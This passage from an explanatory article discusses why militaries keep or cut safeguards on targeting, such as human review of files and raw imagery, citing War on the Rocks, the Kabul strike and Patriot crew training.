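Rivals would find it hard to agree to slow down together, because they can't use satellites to check how long a reviewer abroad looked at a file, as they can to count missile launchers. Each army would need its own reasons to keep the measures. War on the Rocks argues that restraint holds alliances together and sustains public support for a war. It adds that commanders have every incentive to want good safeguards, because a wrong strike can end their career and perhaps send them to prison. That incentive may be weaker than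 the article suggests, since the Pentagon disciplined nobody for the Kabul strike.

Militaries also cut safeguards without pressure from a rival, as they did with the Patriot crews' training and the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams. A safeguard that makes a weapon useless won't last either, as Hawley's complaint about the permission rule for Patriot suggests. Safeguards that also help an army fight are the most likely to last. For example, an analyst who studies the raw image first may notice that a launcher is made of cardboard, which saves a missile.
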